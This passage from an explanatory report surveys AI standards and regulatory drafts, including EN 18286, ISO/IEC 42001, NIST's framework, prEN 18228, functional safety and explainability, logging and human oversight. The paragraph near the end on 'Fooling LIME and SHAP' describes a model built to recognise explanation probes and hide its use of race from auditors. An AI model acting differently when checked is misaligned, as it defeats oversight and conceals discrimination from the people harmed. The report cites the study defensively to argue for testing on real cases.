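For each of these, the draft lets the provider follow a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, a "common specification" from the Commission, another standard, or its own technical solution. EN 18286 thus depends on other documents for much of the technical detail, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as part of a wider set of standards.

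The provider also needs procedures for design, testing, data management, suppliers and changes to the system. After the tool goes on sale, the provider must monitor it and report serious incidents. Serious incidents include breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the CV tool could count. The incident control in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 covers only a plan for telling the tool's users, in this case the employers. An annex to EN 18286 gives guidance on consulting people about their fundamental rights, which the CV company could use to plan discussions with groups that represent disabled jobseekers.

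A small company does not need separate paperwork for each standard. The draft lets a provider build its requirements into an existing quality system, and annexes show how its clauses correspond to those of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. The Act also requires the system to be proportionate to the provider's size, as the standards specialist Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, an account of the draft.

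A provider that follows EN 18286 has a presumption of conformity with the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers, because the Official Journal has cited it. An authority that believes the provider has broken those rules has to prove it.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard

When ISO/IEC 42001 came out, some lawyers, including DLA Piper in *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* (2024), expected the EU to make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act. According to Smith, the Commission's AI Office had indicated by May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the final Act.

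The mismatch begins with the definition of risk, which in ISO/IEC 42001 is the "effect of uncertainty", whether good or bad. The CV company could therefore count the chance of winning a large contract as a risk, alongside the chance of discriminating against applicants. The company may adopt a definition based on harm if that suits its work, but a law meant to protect applicants cannot depend on that choice.

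The freedom to leave out controls also conflicts with the Act, under which the company cannot drop human oversight merely because its own risk assessment gave it a low priority. Smith explains that a standard supporting the Act must not let providers make arbitrary choices, such as selecting from a list of controls.

The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 is about people such as applicants, but the standard's goals differ from the Act's, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* points out. The standard's stated purpose is to help an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives", and it lets the organisation's managers decide which remaining risks to accept. EN 18286 takes its objectives from a product safety law, and the provider can't adjust them to suit its business.

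CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, which CEN approved on 13 March 2026. The "EN" prefix means only that it is a European standard, so certification against it does not by itself give a company a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. BSI advises companies that already follow the standard to use the mapping between their existing management system and the Act's obligations.

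### Process certificates and the models behind them

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a process for managing AI, not that its model is safe or fair. Two sellers of CV-screening tools could both earn a certificate by following their own criteria, even if one limits the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates to five percentage points and the other allows twenty.

An auditor could question a limit that discrimination law plainly rules out, because auditors must know the law that applies to AI and both sellers have committed to meeting applicable requirements. But the auditor would be examining how the seller manages its legal duties, and would not have to run any CVs through the tool. AIQI Consortium suggests that a new organisation might gain certification before it is fully operational, when there may be few real results to examine.

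Supporters of management system standards can reply that product tests are unreliable without a sound process. A test covers one version of a model on one set of data, so the result may no longer hold if the seller later retrains the model. A seller that kept no record of where its data came from may have tested the model on CVs already used in training, which would inflate the score. And a seller that didn't choose its criteria in advance could run ten tests and publish only the best result.

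Controls on data provenance, validation criteria and changes address these problems directly. They matter more because, as the AIQI Consortium acknowledges, no widely adopted standard fully covers how to keep a model's performance consistent when developers retrain it.

This reply is a good argument for having a process, but the certificate still can't replace test results. An employer considering the CV tool would learn more about its fairness from recent shortlisting rates for applicants similar to its own than from the certificate. The certificate would then give the employer some reason to believe that the seller had produced those figures carefully and would notice if they got worse. The statement of applicability would also help, since it might show whether the seller tests for bias at all, but the seller only has to make its controls available to outsiders "as appropriate".

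EN 18286 links process to product more closely, because the provider must show how it will meet legal requirements such as those on accuracy and data. When CEN-CENELEC announced the standard's approval, it promised consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. Yet the Act lets providers of most high-risk systems check their own quality management systems. Smith gives biometric identification as the case that requires a check by a "notified body", an outside assessor that a government has designated. The CV company could therefore gain a presumption of conformity under EN 18286 without an outside audit, while the ISO/IEC 42001 audit it pays for does not give it that presumption.

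## Risk management and functional safety standards

EN 18286 requires a provider to manage risk but leaves most of the method to other documents. A developer can use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the international guidance ISO/IEC 23894 or a European draft, prEN 18228. With any of them, the developer looks for what could go wrong with a system, judges how much it matters and decides what to do, but the three define risk differently.

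### Two meanings of risk

ISO 31000, the general standard for managing risk in any organisation, and ISO/IEC 42001 both define risk broadly as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on objectives. Product safety standards, including EN 18286, define it more narrowly as the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, defines both, calling the narrower one "functional safety risk" and the broader one "organizational risk".

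For a company that sells software for sorting emergency patients by urgency, a cheaper rival product is a risk only in the ISO 31000 sense. A missed heart attack is a risk in both senses. The company can reduce its own exposure by buying liability insurance, but that doesn't reduce the patient's chance of dying.

The definition of risk in NIST's framework falls between the two meanings. It combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, which can be good or bad, and covers consequences for individuals and society as well as for the organisation.

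### NIST's framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which Congress called for in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, lists the qualities of a trustworthy AI system. The system should work reliably, avoid endangering people, withstand attacks and faults, protect privacy and keep harmful bias under control. People should also be able to find out how it works, understand its outputs and hold someone responsible for it. The framework groups the work of managing risk into four functions. Some US state laws now reward companies for using the framework.

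The "govern" function covers the whole organisation. Managers write policies, decide who is accountable for each AI system and keep an inventory of the systems in use. The other three functions apply to a particular system. To "map" it, a team describes its purpose, its setting, the people it affects and the ways it could fail. To "measure" it, the team chooses metrics and tests the system, with help from people who did not build it. To "manage" it, the team ranks the risks, responds to the most important ones, records the risks that remain and ensures someone can switch the system off.

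The functions are divided into 72 outcomes. The first outcome under "govern" is that the organisation's policies and practices for AI risk are "in place, transparent, and implemented effectively". This doesn't specify a method, so companies have to translate the outcomes into their own controls. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2025) does this for users of its security controls. It matches the first outcome to a control on maintaining cybersecurity documents, but marks the two as only intersecting, so a company that maintains those documents well would have achieved only part of the outcome.

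NIST also leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. Its firmest advice is that if severe harm is already happening or a catastrophic risk is present, the organisation should safely stop developing and using the system until it can manage the risk. Frontier developers have written separate rules for such cases.

NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies or sectors through "profiles". Its profile for generative AI, dated 26 July 2024 on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, covers 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions. The risks listed in *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an online summary, include leaks of personal data, "confabulation" (false statements that a model presents as fact), and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

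NIST says it is revising the framework, but organisations still use version 1.0. In July 2025 the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The passage most likely to be affected is the third category under "govern", which asks organisations to prioritise workforce diversity, equity and inclusion when they manage AI risk. The instruction does not mention testing for harmful bias, so that could stay in the framework. The instruction also affects the generative AI profile, because two of its 12 risks are information integrity and environmental impacts.

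An executive order of 29 September 2026 required agencies to adopt the term "super intelligence". NIST has since renamed its AI programme, but the team responsible for the framework keeps "AI RMF" in its name. The framework's four functions are unchanged.

### The plan for critical infrastructure

On 7 April 2026 NIST announced a new profile for critical infrastructure, covering sectors such as energy, water and transport (ANSI, *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). NIST has released only a two-page outline. Sheh and Stanley's *Concept Note* (2026) says the profile will help operators choose risk management practices and pass their requirements on to suppliers.

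The outline is more specific about engineering than the main framework. It mentions deterministic behaviour (the same input always produces the same output) and fail-safe operation (a fault leaves the equipment in a safe condition). Its examples include a plant monitoring system that checks for conditions outside the range in which engineers have verified it, and an optimisation system that loses performance gradually under stress and alerts its human supervisors.

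These are sensible aims, but an operator can't yet check a system against them, so an operator choosing a control system this winter has to write its own requirements. An October 2026 overview by the International Organization of Legal Metrology, OIML's *International Standards on AI*, still lists only the concept note. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that operators are adopting AI faster than anyone is learning to protect against its failures. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and warn that fixing mistakes will cost much more once AI is built into the infrastructure.

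### ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), adapts the risk management standard ISO 31000 to AI. It is for organisations that develop, supply or use AI, and it keeps ISO 31000's division into principles, a framework and a process. The framework covers leadership and how risk management fits into the organisation. In the process, the organisation sets its criteria, identifies and analyses risks, compares them with the criteria, treats them and continues to monitor them.

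The AI material is mostly in the annexes. One lists objectives an organisation might have, such as fairness, safety and privacy. Another lists sources of risk, including the level of automation and poor training data, and a third matches risk management tasks to stages in a system's life. A team that has only managed financial or legal risk could use these as a checklist for what it might otherwise miss.

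Under ISO 31000, an organisation can treat a risk by avoiding it, removing its source, making it less likely, limiting its consequences, sharing it through contracts or insurance, or knowingly accepting it. The organisation can also take on more risk to pursue an opportunity, as a hospital might reasonably do by trying a new tool that could shorten waiting times.

Nobody can be certified against ISO/IEC 23894 (TrustThink, *ISO/IEC 23894:2023 Information Technology*, 2025). CEN and CENELEC adopted it unchanged in February 2024 (*EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024*, 2024). But it addresses risk to the organisation's objectives, which is the wrong starting point for the AI Act, so JTC 21 wrote another standard.

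### The European draft, prEN 18228

CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Its scope states that the document "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". The scope was once broader. In February 2026, ETUC described the draft as also considering effects on organisations, markets and society, and reported that a revised scope was awaiting approval.

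The provider begins with the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It identifies hazards and works out how each could lead to harm, then estimates the probability and severity of that harm. It compares the results with criteria for acceptable risk, tests the system and introduces controls. It then judges whether the remaining risks are acceptable, both individually and together. Once the system is in use, the provider collects information and acts on what it learns.

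As in the draft of EN 18286, harm includes interference with fundamental rights. The definitions in the public sample, which the catalogue entry *AI Risk Management* reproduces, count such interference as harm even if the person suffers no loss and never finds out. Under them, an employee of the software company who reads a patient's notes without consent has caused harm. Damage to property or infrastructure counts only when it can affect people's health or rights.

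Risks to rights are hard to assess with a method built on probability and severity. It is harder to rank an invasion of privacy against an unfair refusal of treatment than a broken arm against a bruise. The draft also recognises absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, so an "acceptable level" of interference with them makes little sense. An annex gives guidance on setting criteria for rights, and the definitions recommend consulting affected people or groups that represent them.

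Acceptable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". The draft sets no levels itself, which is understandable because it is meant to cover both exam marking and emergency medicine. The provider must therefore turn this definition into objective criteria. Two providers could follow the standard and accept different levels of risk, although each would have to show how it chose its criteria.

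CEN submitted the draft to public enquiry on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months after the due date in its catalogue. Finland's standards body, SFS (2026), took comments until 9 July, about three weeks before a normal twelve-week enquiry would have ended. The German edition came later, as it had for EN 18286. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives a comment period of 11 September to 11 November. The forecast publication date in the catalogue is 30 March 2027. If the accelerated procedure applies, CEN-CENELEC plans for JTC 21 to start on the next version immediately after publication. prEN 18228 is still a draft, and following it gives no presumption of conformity.

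### One triage tool under all three

Suppose the company's triage software sorts 100,000 emergency patients a year, of whom 2,000 need immediate treatment. Nurses working alone would miss 100 of these 2,000. With the software, the hospital would miss 60.

The improvement is uneven, though. Of the 2,000, 200 speak little of the local language. Nurses would miss 10 of these 200, and the software misses 16. Among the other 1,800, misses fall from 90 to 44.

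A team using NIST's framework should find this problem. In the "map" stage it would note that some patients can't describe their symptoms in the language the software handles best, and in the "measure" stage it would break down the results by language. It would then have to decide whether to release the software, delay it, or limit it to patients it serves well. NIST gives the team good questions to ask, but no rule for deciding whether 16 misses are too many.

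Under ISO/IEC 23894, the company could count the 40 fewer misses as a positive effect on its objectives, and the six extra misses in the smaller group as a negative one, along with possible lawsuits and bad publicity. It might decide that the gain outweighs the loss, insure itself and go ahead. Each company chooses its own objectives, and one that included fairness among them could well decide otherwise.

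Under prEN 18228, neither the insurance nor the company's expected profit would count as reducing the risk. The company would have to compare the risk to the 200 patients with criteria it had already set. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also forbids discrimination based on language, so the company would need to consider interference with the right to non-discrimination as well as physical injury.

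If one criterion were that no group should fare worse than with nurses alone, the software would fail. The company could then send patients who speak little of the local language straight to a nurse. Misses in that group would return to 10, and the total would fall from 60 to 54.

The harm-based approach gives the better result here because a simple fix exists. Without one, a strict criterion could keep the software out of use and leave 40 more patients a year without urgent care. This is the best argument for the ISO 31000 view, which makes a lost benefit visible. But the software benefits some people and harms others, and the company deciding between them is in neither group. I think that justifies asking the company to defend its criteria to an outsider, even if the software should sometimes go ahead.

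The company would also have to follow medical device rules. Device makers already use ISO 14971, the risk management standard from which prEN 18228 takes the idea of a "risk management file". In June, ISO (2026) published TS 24971-2, which gives guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning but excludes devices that use large language models or other generative AI. If the triage software runs on a language model, its maker can't rely on that guidance.

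### Functional safety

Functional safety concerns the protective systems that stop equipment from hurting people. An example is a factory robot's emergency stop. This is a safety function, meaning that it brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular dangerous event occurs. The basic standard is IEC 61508, which applies across industries.

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A safety function needs a higher level the more an installation depends on it to prevent harm. For functions that operate continuously or are called on more than once a year, each level has a maximum rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that would leave people unprotected.

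| Level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than | Failure-free test hours for 95% confidence | Equivalent for one unit running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,200 years |

The test hours in the table come from a model in which a component fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. Its chance of running for t hours without failing is then e^(−λt). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, engineers need a test long enough that a component failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of finishing it without failing. Setting e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives t = ln(20)/λ, or about 3/λ. For a rate of one failure per million hours, t is about 3 million hours. A single dangerous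 failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

A manufacturer can split the test hours across units. A thousand robots would need 3,000 hours each, or 125 days of continuous operation. This only works if they all run the same version of the software, the test conditions match those in real use, and someone notices every dangerous failure. A manufacturer that retrains the model halfway through has changed the system being tested, and would have to justify counting the earlier hours.

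IEC 61508 sets easier targets for safety functions that act less than once a year, expressed as failures per demand. SIL 2 then means failing on fewer than one in 100 demands, and 299 successful trials in a row would show this with 95% confidence. But the trials have to resemble the emergencies that would trigger the function, which are often the situations with the least data.

### Why learned components fit badly

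The failure rates in IEC 61508 mainly help with hardware, whose parts wear out at random. Software fails because of mistakes in its design, so the standard prescribes methods for preventing and finding mistakes, and these methods become stricter at higher safety integrity levels. Engineers normally write a precise specification, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, review the code and test its branches, rather than running the software for hundreds of years to establish that it is safe.

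A learned component undermines this work from the start. The developers of a camera system that detects people, for example, use machine learning because they can't specify in advance exactly which arrangements of pixels show a person. TR 5469 lists related difficulties: engineers can't check one piece of the model's behaviour in isolation, tests cover only a small part of the possible inputs, and the model's response to a new input is hard to predict. Performance can also drift as the surroundings change.

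When the specification and the code provide less evidence, the safety case has to rely more on testing, and the table shows how little testing alone can support. Simulation can supply many more hours, but even a million simulated hours in clear weather would provide almost no evidence about how a system performs in fog. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation on the draft of TR 5469, recommended using simulation to run well-chosen stress tests, with physical tests to check the simulation and reveal problems nobody had thought of.

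TR 5469 sorts AI technologies into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technologies under existing functional safety standards, as they might with a small model whose workings they fully understand. Class II technologies don't fully fit those standards, but engineers can identify other methods that make up the difference. Class III technologies are those for which engineers can't identify such methods. TR 5469 also considers how the AI is used, since a model that designs a safety function on an engineer's computer poses a different problem from one that operates a vehicle's brakes.

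For systems that don't fit the existing standards, the report divides the work into acquiring data, learning from it, and producing outputs. For each stage, developers choose desirable properties, such as robustness, and then the methods and pass marks for checking them. Egawa and Mariani gave the example of image recognition, where a team might set separate targets for single pixels, whole images, sequences of images and the dataset.

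SC 42 is developing a series of technical specifications, TS 22440, to follow TR 5469. Part 1 contains requirements and Part 2 gives guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Part 3 contains worked examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. BSI says the series will also consider how security attacks could make an AI system unsafe. Engineers will need to use a functional safety standard such as IEC 61508 alongside the series.

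### Putting a simpler component in charge

A manufacturer can avoid much of the difficulty by not relying on the learned component for safety. TR 5469 describes using a simpler supervisory component to keep the system within fixed limits, whatever the model outputs.

A hospital robot that delivers medicines might use a learned model to choose its route and speed, while a separate laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object and cuts power to the motor if anything comes too close. Engineers can calculate the minimum safe distance from ordinary physics. A robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then slows by 1.5 metres per second every second needs 1.2 seconds and just over a metre to stop. In that time a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 1.9 metres, so the scanner has to cut the power when the person is about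 3 metres away.

The manufacturer now needs to show that the scanner, its few lines of logic and the brake meet the required SIL, which is familiar work. It doesn't need to prove that the model never steers towards a patient. But the scanner and brake must be separate from the model, because if they all depend on the same computer, one crash could disable them together.

The arrangement reduces performance. A robot that stops for anyone within 3 metres would hardly move in a busy corridor. At 0.5 metres per second it could let people come within about a metre before stopping, but deliveries would take three times as long. A manufacturer might use the learned model at full speed in empty corridors and switch to a slow, conventional controller when people are near. Egawa and Mariani call this pattern a back-up, meaning a safe but less efficient function without AI that takes over when the system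 detects danger.

Supervisors and back-ups depend on a safe state and a simple way to recognise danger. Stopping is safe for a delivery robot, but not for an aircraft in flight. If the robot had to distinguish a patient from a curtain to recognise danger, the supervisor might itself need machine learning.

Where no simple limit or back-up exists, TR 5469's remaining pattern is redundancy, in which several models examine the same situation and the system combines their answers. If two models each miss one person in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same person one time in a million. If a tenth of their mistakes have a shared cause, such as the same gap in the training data, both will miss about one person in 10,000, 100 times as many. Egawa and Mariani therefore recommend using different teams, training data, labelling rules and hardware. These differences make shared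 mistakes less likely, but the manufacturer still has to measure how often they happen.

A supervisor gives only limited protection against wrong judgements by the triage software. It could apply a fixed rule that a nurse must see any patient whose blood oxygen is below 90%, whatever the software recommends. The hospital could test that rule thoroughly in an afternoon, but the rule would not help a patient with normal readings and the early signs of a heart attack.

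## Explainability, transparency and human oversight standards

Fixed safety rules can't catch every wrong judgement an AI system makes, so many systems also rely on a person to notice and overrule bad outputs. That person needs to know what the system is for, why it produced a result and how to stop it. Several standards address these needs, but no published standard sets a minimum score for explanations.

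### Two correct explanations of one score

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with the formula 2a + b, where a is years in the current job and b is savings in thousands of euros. An applicant with three years and €5,000 scores 11, one point short of the 12 the lender requires, and asks which factor counted most.

The lender can answer with a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the score. To calculate one, the developer must first choose a baseline, a reference applicant for comparison. If the score is a simple weighted sum of the inputs, each contribution is the input's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline's. Shapley values and integrated gradients, two widely used methods, both give this result in this case.

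| Baseline | Baseline score | Contribution of job (a) | Contribution of savings (b) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (2, 1) | 5 | 2 × (3 − 2) = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 6 |
| Average applicant who has just changed jobs (0, 4) | 4 | 2 × (3 − 0) = 6 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 7 |

Savings matter most with the first baseline, and the job matters most with the second. Both attributions are correct because they use different baselines. But an applicant who hears only one of them may conclude that the other factor was the weak point.

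Both attributions would pass a faithfulness test, which checks whether an explanation reflects how the model works, for instance by changing an input to its baseline value and measuring how far the score moves. If the lender changes a from 3 to 2, the score falls by 2, as the first attribution predicts. If it changes a from 3 to 0, the score falls by 6, as the second predicts. A standard would therefore have to deal with the baseline separately from faithfulness.

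With more complicated models, the developer also needs a rule for dividing the points between inputs. For example, if the score were a × b and the baseline (0, 0), removing either input would reduce the score from 15 to 0.

The lender could avoid baselines by telling the applicant that another €1,000 in savings, or another six months in the job, would have been enough. This is more useful to someone who wants to apply again, although the lender still decides which change to mention.

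### What the explainability documents ask for

ISO/IEC TS 6254 first considers who an explanation is for, since a system may be explainable to its engineers but not to its customers. A developer looking for a fault needs to know how the model works internally. A judge using an automated bail assessment may want to know how reliable the score is in that case. For a loan applicant, ISO/IEC considers it more useful to emphasise factors the applicant can understand and control, and accepts that such an explanation may prioritise comprehension over faithfulness to the model.

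The document follows a system from inception to retirement. Developers build the part that produces explanations along with the rest of the system, evaluate it during verification and validation, and reconsider it when they re-evaluate the system. The methods fall into four families:

- empirical analysis, such as removing a component and seeing what changes
- post hoc methods, including attribution, which analyse a model after training
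- components simple enough for people to follow directly
- designs that produce explanatory information as they work

In TS 6254, an explanation can express either a "rationale" or a "justification", so it need not be faithful to how the decision was made. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision. A justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, with no assumption about what actually affected it. Suppose a lender's model rejected someone because of their postcode, but their savings were also low enough to justify a rejection. The lender could cite the savings and still have given an explanation under TS 6254.

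TS 6254 also defines "behavioural accuracy", which is how closely the decisions an explanation would lead to match those the system makes. A lender could measure this by giving staff the explanation, asking them to predict the outcome of 100 new applications and counting the correct predictions. A high count would show that the explanation is a good guide to the model's decisions, but not that the model used the same reasons. For example, if people in some postcodes tend to have low savings, staff given an explanation based only on savings might predict the decisions of a postcode-based model quite well.

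NIST took a firmer position. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn, Fontana et al., 2021) proposes that a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, that its audience should be able to understand them, and that the explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The fourth principle is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output. The savings explanation would fail the third principle, explanation accuracy. NIST distinguishes this from the accuracy of the decision, since a lender could correctly explain a bad decision to reject an applicant. Developers must still decide how to measure explanation accuracy and how much is enough.

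IEEE 7001, from 2021, sets testable levels of transparency for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, incident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from level 0, no transparency, to level 5. For users, level 1 requires documentation and level 2 requires interactive training material. At level 3, a user can ask why the system has just done something, and at level 4, what it would do in another situation. At level 5, the system provides continuous explanations adapted to the user. An organisation can use the scales to specify a new system or assess an existing one.

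The lender could aim for level 3 by adding a "why?" button. An assessor could confirm that the button works, but level 3 doesn't specify which baseline the answer should use. IEEE 7001's requirement for honest information rules out deliberate deception, but both attributions in the example are honest.

IEEE 2894, published in 2024, describes an architecture for explainable AI. It categorizes explainability techniques and covers when they are needed and how to evaluate their performance. It is a guide, a type of IEEE document that offers options without requiring or recommending any of them.

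There is a reasonable case for leaving the baseline open, because a hospital, a bank and a factory ask different questions, and one compulsory baseline would suit some of those questions poorly. This is a weaker reason for letting developers not disclose the baseline they chose. A lender can disclose it in a few words ("compared with the average applicant"), and a standard could require that in any sector.

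### What to disclose

Transparency includes explaining individual decisions, but an employer or hospital choosing an AI system also needs to know the system's limits and where its data came from. ISO/IEC 12792 organises this information into four levels, and CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard in Europe without changes as *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025).

The context level covers effects on society and the environment, including labour practices. The system level includes intended purposes, limitations and uses the provider advises against. The model level includes the algorithm, the features it extracts and the computing hardware. At the dataset level, a provider can describe where data came from, how it was prepared and which biases it contains.

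These are headings for possible disclosures, and an organisation doesn't have to fill them all in. ISO/IEC 12792 gives reasons for leaving something out: source code may be proprietary, a contract may forbid naming a dataset's funder, and publishing data labellers' pay may invade their privacy. An organisation can also weigh the benefits of disclosing each item against the drawbacks. Two lenders could therefore use the same taxonomy and publish very different amounts. The taxonomy is useful in practice because a customer can ask for a missing item by name, and both sides will know what it means.

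None of the four levels requires the lender to publish its baseline. The model level would be a natural place to record it, next to the formula.

### What to log

A lender investigating a complaint months after a decision needs records from the time it was made. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the draft logging standard that countries voted on between November 2025 and February 2026, groups the triggers for a log entry into three categories. The first covers events in operation, such as a software error or an unusual input. The second covers problems that automated monitoring detects, such as an attack, unwanted bias or a gradual change in the model's performance. The third covers human oversight, such as a loan officer overriding a score.

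A log entry can include the time, the component involved, the type of event, its severity and the data itself. The provider chooses which events to log according to risk and has to explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. This choice can't be final because, according to the draft's introduction, developers often discover what is worth logging only after a system is in use. Logging also takes storage, can slow the system down and creates more personal data to protect.

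CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, adds requirements specific to the EU AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the arrangement as two layers, with the technical work at the international level and the link to the law at the European level. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires the provider to ensure that logs are kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For a lender, that could be a long time, since a pattern of discrimination may emerge only after thousands of decisions. An "event" can also be something that should have happened but didn't, which might include a reviewer's failure to respond to an alert.

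Traceability in the draft means only that the logs should let an authority or the provider verify that a system was running as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. The logs might show that version 4.2 gave the applicant 11 points at 10:32 without showing which factor counted most. A lender that wants to reproduce its original explanation should also log the baseline.

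### The current parts of prEN 18229

The prEN 18229 series, called the AI trustworthiness framework, used to have two parts. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight. Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness, according to DIN's project page *AI trustworthiness framework*, which predates the change. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, still used Part 1's old title in guidance revised on 10 December 2025. By July 2026, Portail Qualité listed three parts, none of them on accuracy.

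| Part | Subject | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft; submitted to public enquiry on 28 May 2026, forecast publication 30 May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft as of 3 November 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft; German comment period ran from 7 August to 7 October 2026 |

The draft numbering has changed, which can mislead anyone using older documents. A 2025 contract requiring compliance with "prEN 18229-2" would have referred to the draft on accuracy and robustness, but the draft with that number now covers transparency.

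Part 1 also relies on EN 18286, ISO/IEC 24970 and the risk management draft prEN 18228 for some of its requirements. Of these, only EN 18286 had been published by July 2026.

Part 2 is the most obvious place for a European rule on explanations. Its scope includes both requirements and guidance, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association VDE, presents the draft as practical help in meeting the Act's transparency duties. JTC 21 could still add provisions for providers to name their baselines or test their explanations for faithfulness.

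### Human oversight

ISO/IEC 42105, which was still in development in July 2026, gives guidance on how people should control and monitor AI systems. According to ISO/IEC, it extends TS 8200, an earlier specification on controllability. In TS 8200, a "control point" is any part of a system's interface where someone can take control, such as a switch. A "controller" can be an authorised human or another external agent, so the definition would allow one AI system to control another, which would not count as human oversight.

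The European draft, Part 3 of prEN 18229, contains requirements. According to the contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), it starts from risk scenarios and the time available to react, then distinguishes three kinds of measure: reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. Reviewing decisions afterwards might be enough for a lender, which can reopen a rejected application a week later. If a hospital robot has to stop within a second or so, a person has no time to respond to an alert. The draft has a separate clause for systems where human intervention in real time isn't feasible.

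The draft also covers four things an overseer may need to do. In the lender's case, a loan officer could disregard the score, override the decision, reverse a rejection that has already taken effect, or put the system into a safe state, perhaps by sending all new applications to staff.

Overseers may not use these powers well. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much, can lead them to approve almost everything. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that under the AI Act, overseers are expected to remain aware of this bias and to decide when not to use an output. Part 3 has a clause on testing for automation bias and another on helping overseers interpret outputs, but no heading for testing whether the interpretation tools reflect what the model did.

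Across all these documents, the closest each comes to checking an explanation is as follows.

| Document | Type | Closest it comes to checking an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Published specification, mainly guidance | Guidance on evaluating the part of the system that explains |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Published taxonomy | Headings for disclosing how the model works |
| IEEE 7001 | Published standard | Graded levels for the functions a system offers, and a demand for honest information |
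| IEEE 2894 | Published guide | Advice on evaluating explanation techniques |
| NIST's four principles | Published report | A principle that explanations should be accurate |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Draft in July 2026 | Records that an investigator could compare with an explanation |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Draft guidance in July 2026 | Guidance for the people who monitor the system |
| prEN 18229-3 | Draft | A clause on testing for automation bias |

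None of the published documents fixes the baseline, requires a faithfulness test or sets a pass mark for one.

### Whether explanations are faithful and useful

The lack of a required test matters more because explanation methods are not dependable. Krishna, Han, Gu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they regularly saw different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. There is no agreed rule for resolving these conflicts, so a company can keep whichever explanation it prefers.

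A dishonest developer can also build a model to fool some popular explanation methods, which feed it thousands of slightly altered inputs and track how its output changes. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard, Jia and colleagues, 2020) showed that these altered inputs often look unlike real data, so a model can learn to recognise them. The researchers built a classifier for criminal defendants that used race to judge real cases and a harmless feature to judge the altered ones. The explanations often pointed to the harmless feature, so an auditor who saw only the explanations could have approved a model that discriminated by race. The result is six years old and concerns particular methods, but it is a good reason for auditors to test the model on real cases too.

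Faithful explanations also have to help the people who receive them. Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing problems and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model and others from a deliberately biased one, with or without a heat map showing which parts of the chest X-ray influenced the prediction.

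| Help the clinicians received | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
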